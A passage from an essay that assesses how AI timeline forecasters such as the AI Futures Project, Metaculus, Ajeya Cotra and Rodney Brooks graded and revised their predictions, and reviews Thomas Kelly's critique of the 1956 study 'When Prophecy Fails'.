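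But they graded their own predictions, and they were gentler on the verbal ones than on the numerical ones. They judged most of the verbal predictions to be on pace, often remarking that a passage "seems" correct. One reader objected that they had predicted "frequently" updated models without saying how often. Another, in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that claims about whether a model is safely aligned can't be graded until something goes wrong. Numerical scores can mislead too. The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI software research scored badly, and Lifland explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting level, and less because of the rate of improvement.

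The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In its December 2025 model, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program, was late 2029. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a move to the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than the scenario. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median earlier, to mid-2028. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* brought the group's dates slightly closer again and added new forecasting methods. On November 10, 2026, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

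Forecasters who revise honestly can't know which way their next revision will go, because if they knew, they would already have made it. Their dates should therefore move in both directions, while a prophet's dates only move later. But the swings are large. When a forecast moves from 2027 to late 2029 and back within two years, readers learn more from it about the latest evidence than about the year. The group also campaigns for regulation, a cause that an early date helps, and it published a governance proposal on the same day as the November update. If the new date is wrong, readers will at least find out soon.

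The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus has also revised its dates. In 2020, its typical forecast put the first general AI about fifty years away, and by early 2025 the forecast date was 2031. Over the next year or two, that date moved later by about as much time as had passed, so the event came no nearer. This shift matches the behavior of the person with a constant 5 percent chance, and it suggests that forecasters learned little in those months about how close general AI was.

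Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which builds on Moravec's method, shows how a precise model helps after a miss. Critics can find which assumption was wrong, which they can't do when a forecast is only a date based on a feeling. Cotra compared the computing needed to train a brain-like AI with what companies would be able to afford, and her median was around 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a retrospective quoted by another reader of the AI 2027 grading, found that she had been close on spending and hardware prices but had greatly underestimated improvements in algorithms. She had assumed that they would make computing 30 percent more effective each year, but the real figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, that is a 243-fold increase instead of a 3.7-fold one.

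### Holding sceptics to the same standard

The science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that the Singularity was a religious vision and that brain scientists were nowhere near understanding how thought works. He later admitted that ChatGPT had surprised him, which passes the third test. The fourth test is harder for him because his argument assumed that engineers would need to understand the brain first, and language models suggest that for many tasks they don't. This doesn't affect his doubts about uploading.

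Cautious forecasters who made numerical predictions have also been badly wrong. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The best model at the time scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022, but the actual score was 50 percent, which they had expected around 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on political and economic questions) gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 percent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025.

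The errors then changed direction in forecasts for the end of 2025. Respondents to a forecasting survey predicted a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual score was 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Cotra scored her own answers at Planned Obsolescence and found the same two mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their minds much over this. People who expected human-level machines before 2030 have more to explain, however, because, as the article notes, they tended to make the more aggressive benchmark forecasts.

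Some sceptics make their predictions easy to check. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, covering the years to 2050, and began grading them a year later in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if something arrives too soon, which is the right way for a sceptic to take a risk. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) treats AI 2027 as far off and puts its own predictions on record, because gloating later wouldn't count without them. It predicts that AI still won't be meaningfully self-improving at the end of 2027 and that nothing particularly scary will happen, though people will disagree about the second prediction whatever happens.

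Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* handles a vague claim better. It defines Anthropic's "powerful AI" precisely enough that the prediction can be proven wrong, and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports that he underestimated time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check. He had expected them to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but found they were about twenty times as long, and then changed his forecast for the year.

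A sceptic who says only that machines don't "really" understand anything has made no forecast. The claim may be true, but no benchmark score can refute it, just as no observation could refute the Millerites who decided, after Christ failed to return in October 1844, that the date had marked an event in heaven's sanctuary.

### "When Prophecy Fails"

People who expect believers to hold firmly to their beliefs after a predicted date passes usually rely, directly or indirectly, on one book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from beings in space. She expected a flood to devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers to rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and their paid observers joined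 the group by pretending to believe.

Festinger and his colleagues wanted to test a theory about people who hold a belief deeply, have given things up for it, and have fellow believers around them. When events plainly contradict the belief, such people feel an unpleasant conflict, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance. Giving up the belief would mean their sacrifices were for nothing. Winning converts eases the conflict, because a belief looks more plausible when more people share it. The theory therefore predicts that believers will recruit harder after a prediction fails.

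According to the book, this happened after no saucer came. Early that morning Martin received a message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Followers who had avoided reporters began telephoning them.

Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with the researchers' own notes, which an archive at the University of Michigan had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's leading follower, wrote letters about the prophecy, and a magazine printed two of them that autumn. *When Prophecy Fails* says that nobody published the first one. The notes also describe Laughead working hard to persuade five visiting boys that they were among the elect. If the group was already recruiting, its burst of telephone calls afterward is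 poor evidence that the failure caused the recruiting.

The psychologists also took part in the events they were supposed to observe. Martin had come to regard Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he mocked her first explanation and walked out. When he came back and said his doubts had gone, she brightened and wrote the message about the light. Another observer invented a dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. Even an honest report of that night would show how one group behaved under pressure from a visiting authority.

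Kelly adds that later studies mostly failed to find the effect. Failed dates shrank a Baha'i group and reduced recruiting among the Jehovah's Witnesses. He thinks reviewers overestimate how often groups survive because surviving groups are much easier to find than defunct ones. By his count, of the five groups that one influential review listed as survivors, two had collapsed at once, one had lost many members, and nobody can verify what became of another.

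His case is weaker on what the believers thought. By his own account, the group held to the new message for several days, and the Laugheads never formally recanted. He treats two remarks as giving up: Martin told an editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. But people explain away failed prophecies with exactly this kind of remark. He also relies on the absence of the flood from Martin's later books, but people leave out embarrassments they haven't disowned. The Debrief's report on the paper, *Alarm Bells Went Off*, accepts that he exposes serious ethical breaches but notes that not everyone thinks he has overturned the older view. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) singles out that passage. One commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, who had read neither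 the book nor the archive, suspected him of overselling the difference.

So critics can't cite Martin's group as proof that failure strengthens belief. They can still say that people reinterpret failed claims to save them, since that doesn't depend on the evidence from Martin's group. Kurzweil did this when he cited the pockets of a travel jacket to defend a failed prediction. AI 2027 did much less of this, although it predicts some of the same things, so the belief doesn't necessarily lead to reinterpretation. Kelly's warning about survivors also applies here, because Kurzweil is famous partly for repeating the same dates for decades, while people who quietly dropped theirs are hard to find and count.

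Most AI forecasters have also never faced a date like December 21, when a prediction clearly failed. Someone who gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening by 2028 is not plainly wrong if it hasn't happened by January 1, 2029, and can go on for years without having to admit an error. Under the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor, Kurzweil loses if no computer has passed their test by the end of 2029, even if he still expects one to pass by 2033.
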